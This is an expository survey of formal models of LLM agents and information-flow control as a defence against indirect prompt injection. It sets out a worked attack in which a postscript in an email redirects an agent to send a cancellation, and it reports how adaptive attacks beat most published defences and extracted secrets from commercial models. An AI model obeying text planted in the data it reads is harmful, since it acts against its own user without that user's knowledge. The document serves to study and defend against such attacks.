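# Formal models of LLM agents and information flow: can a proof show that injected prompts do not alter a computation?

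## Agents, injected prompts and the question a proof would have to answer

A large language model (LLM) takes a text and produces a continuation of it. An LLM agent combines such a model with ordinary software that can act on its replies, for example by opening a mailbox, searching the web, sending a message or paying an invoice. Much of what an agent reads comes from people its user has never met, and any of them can put a sentence in an email or on a web page that the model follows as if the user had typed it. Simon Willison and other programmers named this prompt injection in 2022, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to prevent it by training the models.

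Since 2024 several research groups have approached the problem with information-flow control, a branch of computer security that began in the 1970s and studies which data in a program can influence which results. They model the agent mathematically and prove theorems about it, some of them with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. They hope to prove that planted text does not alter what the agent computes. Whether anyone can prove this depends a good deal on how one interprets the claim.

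### A reminder and a cancellation

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement that most agents share. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, keeps a list of all messages so far, called the conversation. It sends the model the whole conversation and a description of each available tool. The model replies either with text for the user or with a request to call a named tool on particular arguments. The request is only text, which the harness reads before running the tool or declining to. The harness then adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This cycle, called the planner loop, repeats until the model gives a final answer.

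Suppose Alice asks her agent to find the last email from Bob and send him a reminder of the meeting it mentions. On the first pass, the model outputs a call to the tool that fetches email, and the harness appends Bob's message to the conversation. On the second pass, the model's input contains both Alice's request and Bob's email. The model outputs a call to the tool that sends email, with Bob's address, a subject line and a few sentences giving the meeting's time and place. The harness sends the message, and on the third pass the model outputs a reply to Alice confirming that the reminder was sent.

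Suppose that an attacker adds a postscript to the email, apologising, mentioning a family emergency and asking for a cancellation note instead of the reminder. Alice's request, the tools and the harness are unchanged. But the model reads the postscript on the second pass and outputs a request for the harness to send Bob a message saying that the meeting is cancelled. Debenedetti and colleagues used an attack of this kind to introduce CaMeL, a defence they published in 2025. The postscript contains no command to ignore earlier instructions, and Bob could have written it honestly.

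This is an indirect prompt injection, because the text reaches the model through data that a tool returns. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model and acts against whoever built the service. For example, a user might tell a translation service to stop translating and reveal its hidden instructions. An indirect injection makes an agent act against its own user, who may never see the injected text. The research on proofs deals mostly with indirect injection.

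The weakness arises because the harness joins all messages into a single string before it queries the model, even though it tracks which came from Alice and which came from a mailbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* reports a 2026 conference talk on this problem by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. According to Fogel, models process everything as one sequence of tokens, the fragments into which they divide text, and no reliable mechanism enforces a boundary between the user's words and retrieved content.

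### What the attacker controls

A proof needs a threat model, which states what the attacker can and cannot do, and most of this work uses the same one. Alice's request, the harness and the code of the tools are trusted, so the tool that sends mail does only that when the harness calls it. The attacker controls some of the data that tools return, here the text of an email, and may also see some effects of the agent's tool calls, such as a message that arrives in the attacker's own inbox. Costa and colleagues assume all of this. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) makes the same division for an agent that arranges meetings by email, where the user's request is trusted and every reply from the other party is untrusted.

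Costa and colleagues count the language model among the trusted components. This can only mean that nobody has tampered with it, since their guarantee does not depend on the model making good decisions. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, goes further and lets the attacker choose which content the model treats as an instruction and when the model follows it. A theorem proved under that assumption holds however susceptible the model is to injected prompts.

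### Why detection gives no guarantee

The obvious defences are to put a detector in front of the model, often a second model trained to recognise injections, or to train the agent's own model to disregard instructions in tool results. Both may well help against everyday attacks, but both rely on a statistical judgement about wording, and the attacker chooses the wording. If a detector misses one injection in a thousand, an attacker who sends a thousand variants, each with an independent chance of slipping past, gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A clever attacker does better by using each failure to decide what to try next.

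Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), using attacks tuned to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures the same gap on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks with planted injections, by comparing fixed attack templates with a procedure that revises the injection in response to the defended agent's behaviour. On the open model Qwen3-4B, the best attack's success rate, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% with templates to 41.8% with revision. Some defences that had looked strongest against templates let through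 up to half of the revised attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was narrower, at 11.5 percentage points. Both models are small, so the exact figures may not hold for the models behind commercial agents.

Larger models are not obviously safer, though. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an automated attacker while their default safety settings were active. All three revealed every secret planted in them, and the first two did so within ten rounds. The study also tested nine configurations of defences against more than 20,000 attacks, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was a check in ordinary application code, which inspected each response before the user received it and let no secret out in 15,000 attacks. That result is encouraging but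 not a guarantee, because, as Dongol notes, benchmarks cannot show that no attack succeeds. Filtering out a few known secrets is also easier than telling a wrong cancellation from a right one.

More training on attacks does not reliably help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reported research in which such training left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one repeated. According to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*, OpenAI has said that injection against AI browsers is unlikely ever to disappear, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that it may never be fully mitigated.

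It is therefore appealing to ignore what the text says and record where it came from. An attacker can reword a postscript endlessly, but no wording changes the fact that it arrived in an email from outside. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper about detectors, acknowledges that the defences which last under adaptive attack tend to use properties the attacker cannot easily change, such as provenance. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, written for developers, describes a method that labels data on arrival, carries the labels along to whatever the agent derives from it, and checks them before each tool call. The check is ordinary code and does not depend on the model's judgement.

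### Labels and how they combine

A label is a two-part tag on a value. The integrity part records how much the value's sources can be trusted, and the confidentiality part records who may learn the value. In the simplest version, integrity is either trusted or untrusted and confidentiality is either public or secret, so there are four possible labels.

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) orders labels so that *a* ⊑ *b* means data with label *a* may flow to a place with label *b*. Public data may go into a secret file, but secret data may not go into a public one, so public ⊑ secret. For integrity, trusted ⊑ untrusted, because treating reliable data as unreliable does no harm, whereas treating unreliable data as reliable is the mistake the agent makes with the postscript. When each label pairs integrity with secrecy, one pair lies below another if both of its parts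 do. So (trusted, public) is at the bottom and may flow anywhere, while (untrusted, secret) is at the top and may flow only to places with the same label. Between them are (trusted, secret) and (untrusted, public), neither of which may flow to the other.

A value that depends on several sources needs a label at least as high as each of theirs. The lowest label that will do is their join, written ⊔, and an ordered set of labels in which any two have a join is, near enough, a lattice. (Strictly, a lattice also has greatest lower bounds, which play no part here.) With pairs, one computes the join part by part. Alice's request is trusted and, by the usual convention, public. Bob's email comes from outside and holds nothing confidential. A reminder that depends on both has the label

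(trusted, public) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, public).

Suppose the agent also consults Alice's calendar, which is reliable but private. Combining the calendar with the email gives

(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret),

which is higher than either input. The draft may now contain things that outsiders should not learn, and an outsider may have had a hand in writing it. The harness should be most careful with this combination. Microsoft describes a coding agent that reads a bug report which an attacker has posted in public, then opens a private repository, and is about to copy private material into a public comment. By then its context has the label (untrusted, private), and the policy forbids posting to a public channel.

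Practical systems often use finer labels. A confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read a value, and the join of two such labels is then their intersection. In another of Microsoft's examples, an agent finds two emails in Alex's inbox: a preview of the quarterly sales from Priya, which Alex and Priya may read, and a question about sales from Marco, which Alex and Marco may read. An answer that depends on both emails has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own authority. The same rule blocks both careless disclosures like this one, which involves no attacker, and deliberate theft. Integrity labels can likewise be sets of possible authors, and their join is the union, since anyone who contributed to either source may have contributed to the result.

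### Noninterference

So far a label is only an annotation, and a badly written harness could attach a wrong one. The standard test of whether labels are right is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Informally, it holds when two runs of a system look the same to an observer if they differ only in inputs that the observer isn't allowed to depend on.

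For confidentiality, the input that changes is the secret and the observer is the attacker. If Alice's agent runs once with a doctor's appointment on Tuesday and once with the appointment on Thursday, and everything that reaches the attacker is the same in both runs, the attacker has learnt nothing about the appointment. For integrity, the input that changes is the attacker's text and the observer is whatever part of the output is labelled trusted. The agent's outbox holds a cancellation when the agent runs with the postscript and a reminder when it runs without it, so a system that labels the outbox trusted violates noninterference.

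A system that labels the outbox untrusted can satisfy noninterference and still send the cancellation email if nothing checks the label first. The check belongs at the sink, the operation with consequences, which here is the tool that sends mail. Noninterference makes the label reliable, so the check can use it to stop the message.

That check can also block legitimate actions. In the example, the model needs Bob's email to write even the legitimate reminder, so the reminder and the cancellation are both marked untrusted, and a harness that refuses to send anything influenced by an email blocks both. Much of the design work in this field aims to reduce this overblocking. The best-known attempt is the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans without reading untrusted data and another reads that data but can't call tools.

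### What the question leaves open

A proof that injected prompts do not alter a computation has to specify which computation it covers. It might cover part of an agent's behaviour, such as the decision to send a message or the choice of recipient. It cannot cover the model's own computation, because a model generally gives different replies to different texts and would be useless otherwise. It also cannot cover everything Alice's agent does, since the reminder should contain the time given in Bob's email. Costa and colleagues describe a policy for a messaging tool that requires the call and the recipient to come from a trusted context but allows the message itself to depend on untrusted data. Under that policy, the postscript could not redirect Alice's mail to a stranger, but it might still produce the cancellation, which goes to the right person and differs from the reminder only in content.

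Whether an injection has altered a computation also depends on what the attacker can observe. Dongol distinguishes attackers who see only the content and order of the messages they receive, attackers who also see when each step happens, and others who see which requests the harness refuses. An agent can be secure against one kind of attacker and still leak information to another. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves the exact text of a reply, and an injection makes the agent try to send private data. The harness allows the injected message only if the private data equals the approved reply. The attacker receives one message with the same text either way, but it arrives a step earlier if the two match, so an attacker who can observe the timing learns that they are equal.

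The property to be proved can also be too strong. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly use a tool with public effects again. Dongol points out that it would rule out an assistant whose whole job is to tell people when Alice is free. Both therefore prove weaker properties.

The proofs also depend on assumptions. Costa and colleagues prove their result for a deterministic model, which always gives the same reply to the same conversation, although models in use commonly pick their words partly at random. Dongol requires a plan that exists before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a trusted interpreter to carry it out. Proofs that rely on labels also assume that somebody has labelled the sources correctly. If the mailbox tool marks Bob's email as trusted, the agent can send the cancellation even though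 the theorems still hold. A theorem may also concern a different harm. Dongol's theorems are about leaks and exclude cases in which an injection makes the agent act without disclosing anything. The note that calls off Alice's meeting discloses nothing private, so an agent with a machine-checked proof of security in this sense could still send it.

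## Planner loops and conversations as mathematical objects

Proving a theorem about Alice's agent requires definitions of what a message is, what a tool does and when the harness stops. Costa and colleagues give a compact set of definitions that divides the planner loop into an outer loop, which interacts with the language model, the tools and the user, and a planner, a function that picks the outer loop's next step. The outer loop is the same for every agent they study, so two designs differ only in their planners.

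### The loop and the basic planner

A text is a finite sequence of tokens, and a conversation is a list of messages of four kinds. A *User* message comes from Alice, a *ToolCall* message is the model's request for a tool, a *Tool* message holds the result, and an *Assistant* message is a reply in ordinary language. (The developer's standing instructions to the model count as part of the first User message.)

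The planner answers each new message with one of three actions:

- Query *h T*: send the model the messages *h* and a description of the tools *T*.
- MakeCall *f args*: run the tool *f* on the arguments *args*.
- Finish *r*: stop, and give the user the reply *r*.

The language model is a function *M*, which takes a list of messages and a list of tools and returns either a ToolCall or an Assistant message. Tools are functions as well, although they change things in the world. To allow for this, Costa and colleagues put everything that the tools can read or alter into a single object, the datastore. Alice's would hold her inbox, her outbox and her calendar. A tool takes a datastore and some arguments, and returns a datastore and a text:

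*f*(*d*, *args*) = (*d*′, *res*).

The tool that sends email returns a datastore with one more message in the outbox and everything else unchanged.

The outer loop takes the planner's memory σ, the datastore *d* and the latest message *m*. It first applies the planner *P* to get a new memory and an action, *P*(σ, *m*) = (σ′, *action*), and then does one of three things:

- If the action is Query *h T*, then Loop(σ, *d*, *m*) = Loop(σ′, *d*, *M*(*h*, *T*)).
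- If the action is MakeCall *f args*, then Loop(σ, *d*, *m*) = Loop(σ′, *d*′, Tool *res*), where (*d*′, *res*) = *f*(*d*, *args*).
- If the action is Finish *r*, then Loop(σ, *d*, *m*) = *r*.

The definition is recursive because the loop calls itself on new inputs in the first two cases. The loop ends only when it reaches a Finish, and it may never reach one.

The simplest planner, which Costa and colleagues call the basic planner, reproduces the ordinary cycle from Alice's example. Its memory is the conversation so far. It returns a Query after a User or Tool message, the matching MakeCall after a ToolCall, and a Finish after an Assistant message. For Alice's request *q* and Bob's email *b*, the run goes as follows.

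| Step | Message to the planner | Planner's action | What the outer loop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User *q* | Query with 1 message | Gets a request for the fetching tool from *M* |
| 2 | ToolCall fetch (Bob) | MakeCall fetch (Bob) | Runs the tool on *d*₀ and gets *b* |
| 3 | Tool *b* | Query with 3 messages | Gets a request for the sending tool from *M* |
| 4 | ToolCall send (Bob, reminder) | MakeCall send (Bob, reminder) | Runs the tool, so *d*₀ becomes *d*₁ with a reminder in the outbox |
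| 5 | Tool "sent" | Query with 5 messages | Gets a confirmation *r* from *M* |
| 6 | Assistant *r* | Finish *r* | Returns *r* to Alice |

Now suppose the run starts from a datastore that differs from *d*₀ only in the attacker's postscript to *b*. Steps 1 and 2 are the same as before, because neither *P* nor *M* has yet received anything from the datastore. At step 3, *M* receives a different list of messages and may therefore return a different result, so the request at step 4 can be for a cancellation. The basic planner passes this request on because it checks only the kind of message.

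A designer can therefore intervene at step 4, by having the harness refuse the call before it runs the tool, or at step 3, by having it keep *b* out of the query. Another planner by Costa and colleagues does the latter by storing a tool's result in memory and showing the model only a name for it.

Hiding results from the model limits which tasks a planner can complete, and the same definitions can express this limit. Costa and colleagues define a task as a user request, a list of tools and a set of possible starting datastores, and they specify which sequences of actions would solve the task for each datastore. A planner realises the task with a given model if, from every starting datastore, the loop produces a sequence that solves the task for that datastore. A task is data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final reply solve it from every starting datastore. For example,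 sending Bob a sentence that Alice has dictated is data independent. Completing whatever is due today on Alice's to-do list is data dependent because different lists need different calls, and a planner that never lets the model see the list cannot realise this task.

### A programming language for agents

The outer loop can only query the model, run a tool and repeat. Some agents have the model write a whole program and then run it, or start a side conversation and later discard it. Each new design would need a new loop and a new proof. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) instead defines a small programming language, LLMbda, in which one can write the harness of any such agent. The paper's theorems apply to every program in the language.

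LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a language built entirely from functions that Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s. The lambda calculus has three kinds of expression. A variable is a name such as *x*. A function λ*x*. *e* takes an input *x* and returns the value of *e*. An application *e*₁ *e*₂ gives the input *e*₂ to the function *e*₁. To evaluate (λ*x*. *x* + 1) 5, one replaces *x* by 5 in the body, which gives 5 + 1, and then 6. (Numbers and addition can also be encoded as functions.) Other familiar constructs are abbreviations, such as "let *x* = *e*₁ in *e*₂" for (λ*x*. *e*₂) *e*₁. LLMbda is call-by-value, meaning that one evaluates the input completely before substituting it. It is also untyped, so a programmer can write a meaningless expression such as 5 applied to 3, but its evaluation gets stuck.

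To this Garby and colleagues add a conversation, which the program carries along as it runs, and four operations on it:

- **send** *e* evaluates *e*, turns the result into text and adds it to the conversation as a prompt.
- **recv** draws a response from the language model, given the conversation so far, and adds it to the conversation. It then parses the response as an expression of LLMbda and evaluates that.
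- **fork** *e* saves the conversation, evaluates *e*, and restores the saved conversation, keeping only the value of *e*.
- **clear** empties the conversation.

Programs mostly use a derived operator that sends a prompt and returns the reply:

@*e* = (λ_. recv) (send *e*).

The underscore stands for an input that the function ignores, in this case the empty value that send returns. Because evaluation is call-by-value, the input (send *e*) is evaluated first, which adds the prompt to the conversation. The function's body, recv, then fetches the response. The prompt therefore precedes the response without any special rule about their order.

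In one of the paper's examples, a program sends the model a long prompt explaining the format of British postcodes, then asks about three addresses, each in a separate fork. Each fork inherits the explanation, but the model never sees one address while working on another. A program can also fork and then clear, so that the model answers a prompt with no history, and then return to the main conversation. The dual-LLM pattern needs this isolation for its quarantined model. An LLMbda program can provide it in one line, so the language doesn't need a built-in feature for it.

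### Running what the model writes

A response is text, and a language model can easily get the syntax of an unfamiliar language wrong. The parser therefore returns a pair, either *true* with the expression it found or *false* with an error message, and the program can inspect the pair and decide what to do. Garby and colleagues give a retry loop that sends the error message back to the model and asks again. When they asked GPT-5.2 for the factorial function, the third attempt parsed, and the result was

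λ*f*. λ*n*. if *n* = 0 then 1 else *n* × *f*(*n* − 1).

This is now an ordinary function, which the program can store, pass around or apply. It differs from the factorial function in taking another function *f* as its first input. One has to supply the factorial function itself as *f*, usually with a standard device called a fixed-point combinator. The retry loop accepted the response because it only checks that the response parses. A longer example in the paper also runs the generated function on two test cases and retries if either fails.

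Alice's agent can be written in LLMbda in the same way. Her mailbox is a record that holds the last email and a queue of outgoing messages, and the tools are functions on that record. The program instructs the model to reply with either a final answer or a tool call, and loops until it gets an answer. Garby and colleagues ran this agent with GPT-4o. It queued the reminder when given the plain email, but queued a message to Bob with the subject "Meeting Cancellation" when the postscript was added. This shows that the formal agent has the same weakness as the real one, though one run of each is not enough to tell how often the attack works.

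They also wrote a version that requests the whole plan before it reads any email. In their example, GPT-5.2 returned a function that takes the mailbox, extracts the sender's address through a separate, isolated query, and sends that address a fixed sentence about a scheduled meeting. The program then applies this function to the mailbox. The sentence doesn't give the meeting time because GPT-5.2 wrote it before the program had read any email.

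### How to read the evaluation judgement

Garby and colleagues define evaluation by rules for deriving statements of the form

*pc* ⊢ *C*, *e* ⇓ *C*′, *V* ▷ *w*, *s*.

Aloud, this is: "under the program-counter label *pc*, starting from conversation *C*, the expression *e* can evaluate to the value *V* and leave the conversation *C*′, with probability *w*, if the model gives the responses *s*." Symbol by symbol:

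- *pc* is the label of the data that decided which branch of the program is now running. A whole program starts with the lowest label, written ⊥, because no data has decided anything yet.
- ⊢ separates this background information from the statement proper.
- *C* is the conversation before evaluation, with a label attached, and *e* is the expression to evaluate.
- ⇓ means "evaluates to", in as many steps as it takes.
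- *C*′ is the conversation afterwards and *V* is the resulting value, which also carries a label.
- ▷ introduces the record of what the model contributed. The trace *s* lists its responses in order, and *w* is the probability of getting exactly those responses.

The rules build these statements from smaller ones. To evaluate an application *e*₁ *e*₂, one evaluates *e*₁, then *e*₂, then the body of the function with the input substituted. Each evaluation starts from the conversation the previous one left. The probability of the whole evaluation is the product of the three probabilities, and its trace is the three traces joined in order.

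All the randomness comes from recv. Leaving labels aside, suppose the model responds to conversation *c* with *r* with probability *p* > 0. Suppose also that the parsed form of *r*, starting from *c* with *r* added, evaluates to *V* with probability *w* and trace *s*. Then recv evaluates to *V* with probability *p* × *w*, and its trace is *r* followed by *s*. Evaluating the parsed response has its own trace because code that the model writes may query the model again.

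The rule for recv allows any response of positive probability, so a program generally has many derivations, one for each trace. The probability that it ends in a particular conversation with a particular value is the sum of *w* over all traces that lead there. Garby and colleagues call the table of these probabilities the program's denotation. The probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some responses may make the program loop forever or get stuck, and those traces lead to no final state.

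### Two flips of a biased coin

In one of the paper's examples, a program sends the prompt *p*₁, which asks the model to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3 and to reply 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The program then sends *p*₂, which asks the model to flip again, and returns the sum of the two replies, which is the number of heads. We assume an ideal model that replies 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, regardless of the conversation.

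If the replies are 1 and then 0, the judgement for the program *e* is

⊥ ⊢ ⊥:[ ], *e* ⇓ ⊥:[*p*₁, 1, *p*₂, 0], ⊥:1 ▷ 0.21, [1, 0].

The program begins with an empty conversation and ends with one of four messages. A trace with one head has value 1 and probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Every label is ⊥ because nothing here is secret or untrusted. The four possible traces together give the program's whole denotation.

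| Replies | Final conversation | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | [*p*₁, 1, *p*₂, 1] | 2 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| 1, 0 | [*p*₁, 1, *p*₂, 0] | 1 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| 0, 1 | [*p*₁, 0, *p*₂, 1] | 1 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| 0, 0 | [*p*₁, 0, *p*₂, 0] | 0 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

The probabilities add up to 1 because this program always finishes. The two middle rows have the same value but count as different outcomes because their conversations differ. They should be counted separately, because if the program then asked the model which flip had come up heads, the answer would depend on which conversation had taken place.

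If each flip instead runs inside a fork, the program still adds up the replies, but each fork restores the conversation when it ends, so all four runs finish with the empty conversation. The outcomes then differ only in value, and the two traces with one head lead to the same final state. Their probabilities add, which gives the binomial distribution for two independent flips, with probability 0.49 for no heads, 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42 for one, and 0.09 for two.

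The flips are independent because the model is ideal, not because the conversations are forked. A real model that received "flip it again" in an empty conversation would lack the context to identify what to flip, and even with that context it is not guaranteed to produce heads 30% of the time. The semantics takes the model's probabilities as given and computes their consequences for the program.

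### Function, distribution or answer book

Costa and colleagues treat the language model as a deterministic function, while Garby and colleagues treat it as a probability distribution over responses for each conversation. If both forks in the coin example send the same prompt, a deterministic function would give both the same response, so the program would return 2 every time or 0 every time, and never 1.

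The basic planner's conversation grows with every message, so it never sends the model the same list of messages twice in one run. For any run with a random model, some deterministic function would therefore have given the same replies. But that function doesn't capture how likely the run was, which matters once an attacker can make some replies likelier without determining them.

One cannot run a probability distribution, so Garby and colleagues also describe the model as an oracle, a table of replies fixed in advance. The entry for the number *i* and the conversation *c* is the reply that the program gets if its *i*-th use of recv (counting from 0) happens when the conversation is *c*. With the table fixed, the program has only one possible run, which an interpreter can compute step by step. Because entries depend on *i*, two forks with the same prompt can get different replies. If they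 depended on the conversation alone, both flips would come from a single entry, and the probabilities would be 0.3 for two heads and 0.7 for none.

To recover the distribution, we fill in each entry of the book with an independent draw from the model's distribution for that entry's conversation. In the original program, the run in which heads comes before tails reads the entry for (0, [*p*₁]), which must be 1, and then the entry for (1, [*p*₁, 1, *p*₂]), which must be 0. A random book has both values with probability 0.3 × 0.7. The other entries don't matter because the run never reads them. Garby and colleagues prove that, in general, the probability that the interpreter reaches a given final state with a random book equals the probability in the denotation. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant.

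The interpreter is also written in Lean, so the theorem applies to the program that actually runs. In live use, looking up an entry sends an HTTP request to a model provider. The proofs treat this lookup as reading from one fixed answer book among all the possible ones, and they assume that real replies behave like independent draws from a fixed distribution. That seems a reasonable approximation, but it would fail if a provider cached its replies or changed the model during a run. The authors know of no earlier harness for which anyone has verified the program that calls the model.

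### What these definitions leave out

In both formalisations, the environment changes only when the agent acts. Costa and colleagues' datastore changes only when a tool runs, so their definitions don't cover an email that arrives between steps 2 and 4. They also exclude timing and the length of network packets from what an attacker can observe. In LLMbda, all data sources are inside the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation. To test an agent on AgentDojo, they translate the benchmark's simulated bank into an LLMbda record, run the program on it, and copy the final record back into the benchmark. This works for a simulation, but a real bank's data can change while the program runs.

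One remedy is for the oracle to supply responses from the outside world as well as from the language model. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) defines an agent as a function of the system data its role allows it to see and a stream of outside responses. This single stream contains language model replies, tool outputs and decisions by a person at a terminal. Agents cannot send each other messages under this definition, so one agent cannot pass an injected prompt directly to another, but the definition also excludes many of the multi-agent systems people build.

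Neither Costa and colleagues' loop nor LLMbda has any concurrency. LLMbda's rules run the three postcode questions in sequence, even though the questions do not depend on one another. Calls to a language model are slow, and this problem motivates two other languages built on the lambda calculus.

*Opportunistically Parallel Lambda Calculus* (2024) introduces OPAL, a scripting language that runs calls to a language model in parallel without instructions from the programmer. For example, a function might add the reply to the prompt "bar" to its input, which is itself the reply to the prompt "foo". Under call-by-value, the program must wait for the reply to "foo" before sending "bar", although neither prompt depends on the other. OPAL can send both at once, but it has to handle randomness correctly. When a program computes the same expression twice, a compiler for an ordinary functional language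 may compute it once and reuse the result. If the expression is a coin flip, this turns two independent flips into one flip counted twice. The answer book's numbering prevents the same mistake.

*Quasar* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to programs that the language model writes. It separates internal code, such as loops and conditionals, from external calls, which affect the world or query another model. Running a program means rewriting it, one piece at a time, until nothing is left to rewrite. One example program checks whether a photograph shows an alcoholic drink. An external call finds the drinks in the picture and returns two image patches. The interpreter then replaces the loop over patches with one question for each patch and sends both at once. The answers are "no" and "yes", the conditionals simplify, and the program reduces to the value *true*. The order of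 rewriting does not affect the result (assuming, presumably, that the external calls give the same answers).

This freedom about order also reduces the number of approval requests. Many coding agents stop and ask the user before each external call, and users tire of this and click yes. Quasar's interpreter continues as far as it can without permission, collects all the calls that are ready, and asks about them together. In the photograph example, the user answers two requests instead of three. If the user refuses, the program ends.

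Language models have never seen Quasar code, so Mell and colleagues have them write a restricted form of Python, which a translator converts to Quasar. The restriction reduces accuracy only slightly. On AgentDojo tasks, 63.4% of the programs gave the right result, compared with 64.5% for unrestricted Python, and the figure rose to 67.7% when the model could correct its code after translator errors. But as Garby and colleagues point out, neither OPAL nor Quasar addresses prompt injection. Alice might catch the cancellation if Quasar showed it to her for approval and she read it.

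### Protocols between agents

Computer scientists have long used process calculi, such as Tony Hoare's CSP and Robin Milner's π-calculus, to model programs that run at the same time and exchange messages. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that these calculi must be modified to fit language models, because messages between LLM agents have no formal type and their meaning can drift from one exchange to the next without an obvious error at any step. The paper keeps the related actor model's idea that each participant is a closed box that reacts to messages.

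A more concrete approach is to write down the whole conversation and derive each agent's part from it. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) does this with a language based on diagrams that show who sends what to whom and in which order. A procedure called projection turns the overall plan into a separate program for each agent. The resulting programs can never deadlock, meaning they can never all end up waiting for one another. This holds even if a language model writes the plan while the system is running, as long as the plan passes the validator. The paper leaves for future work a more common reason for such a system to hang, which is a call to a language model that never returns.

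Session types similarly specify which message may come next in a conversation, and a compiler checks that each party's program follows that order. A compiler cannot check a language model in this way, so *Concordat* (2026) enforces the protocol while the agent runs. The developer writes the agent as a Python class, with its tools as methods, and marks the states in which each tool is legal. On each turn, the harness offers the model only the tools that are legal in the current state.

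Developers more often put the rule in the prompt and hope the model follows it, and tests of the outcome may not reveal when it doesn't. In *Concordat*'s experiments on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, most conversations that broke the rule still counted as successes, often because the customer got the booking they wanted. A protocol of this kind could stop an injected prompt from making Alice's agent use a tool too early. It would not stop the cancellation, because the agent sends it with the same tool, and at the same point in the conversation, as the reminder.

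## How labels follow untrusted text through an agent

Tracking trust through the planner loop requires a label on every message, tool argument and item in the datastore, and a rule for labeling anything new that the agent produces. For ordinary code the rule is easy to find, because the program shows which inputs each operation uses. A sum, for example, depends only on its two terms. There is no comparable way to see which inputs a language model's output depends on. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) points out that every token of the input can contribute to the output. Measuring how much each token contributes typically requires access to the model's internals, which most providers don't give.

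### The conservative rule

Costa and colleagues therefore assume that everything in the query influenced the response. If the planner sends the model messages with labels ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, the response gets the label

ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊔ ℓ_T,

where ℓ_T is the label of the tool descriptions. This is normally (trusted, public), so it adds nothing.

The rule is sound, meaning that it never gives a response more trust than its sources deserve. Suppose a response comes out trusted. A join is trusted only if all its parts are, so every message in the query was trusted. Now take a second run that differs only in untrusted data and has reached the same query. It sends the model exactly the same messages, so a deterministic model returns the same response, and a random one draws from the same distribution. If any message had been untrusted, the response would have been untrusted too, and the rule promises nothing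 about untrusted responses. The argument makes no assumption about the model's judgement. It needs only that the listed messages are the model's whole input, which would be false of a service that remembers things from earlier conversations. (It also assumes that both runs reach the same query. Untrusted data can affect which query comes next, and the next section deals with these implicit flows.)

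A tool call has one label for the choice of tool and one for each argument. The result's label is the join of these labels and those of everything in the datastore that the tool may read. Everything the tool may write gets the same label. So a trusted call to the fetching tool returns an untrusted result if the inbox is untrusted.

Here is the reminder example again, with the basic planner and a policy that allows a consequential call only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. Sending email counts as consequential, but fetching it does not.

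| Event | Label of the conversation | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Alice asks for a reminder to Bob | (trusted, public) | |
| The model requests the fetching tool | (trusted, public) | No check needed |
| The tool returns Bob's email | (untrusted, public) | |
| The model requests the sending tool | (untrusted, public) | Refused |

The harness would also block the honest reminder, as well as later requests that have nothing to do with Bob. Suppose Alice then asks the agent, in the same conversation, to book a table at a restaurant she names. Her request is trusted, but the planner sends the whole conversation to the model, including Bob's email, so the response is untrusted and the harness blocks the booking. A join is never lower than any of its parts, so adding trusted messages cannot lower the label, and the harness will block every later consequential action in the conversation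 because of that one email.

This is overtainting, and it can happen by accident. In one test by Costa and colleagues, the user named the Slack channel to use, but the model still called a tool to list all the channels. The list was untrusted, so this unnecessary call lowered the integrity of the conversation. Confidentiality labels build up in the same way once an agent has read something secret, such as Alice's calendar.

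The rule has the same effect in LLMbda. Sending a prompt replaces the conversation's label with the join of that label and the prompt's. The interpreter evaluates the response with the conversation's label as the program-counter label, so whatever the generated code computes has at least that label. When Garby and colleagues ran their version of Alice's agent, the reminder and the cancellation were both labeled untrusted. They also define a sending tool that requires a trusted subject and body, and note that this agent could never use it.

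### Two models and a controller

One approach is to keep untrusted text out of the conversation in which the agent plans. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed doing this with two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison assumes that it may be compromised at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them.

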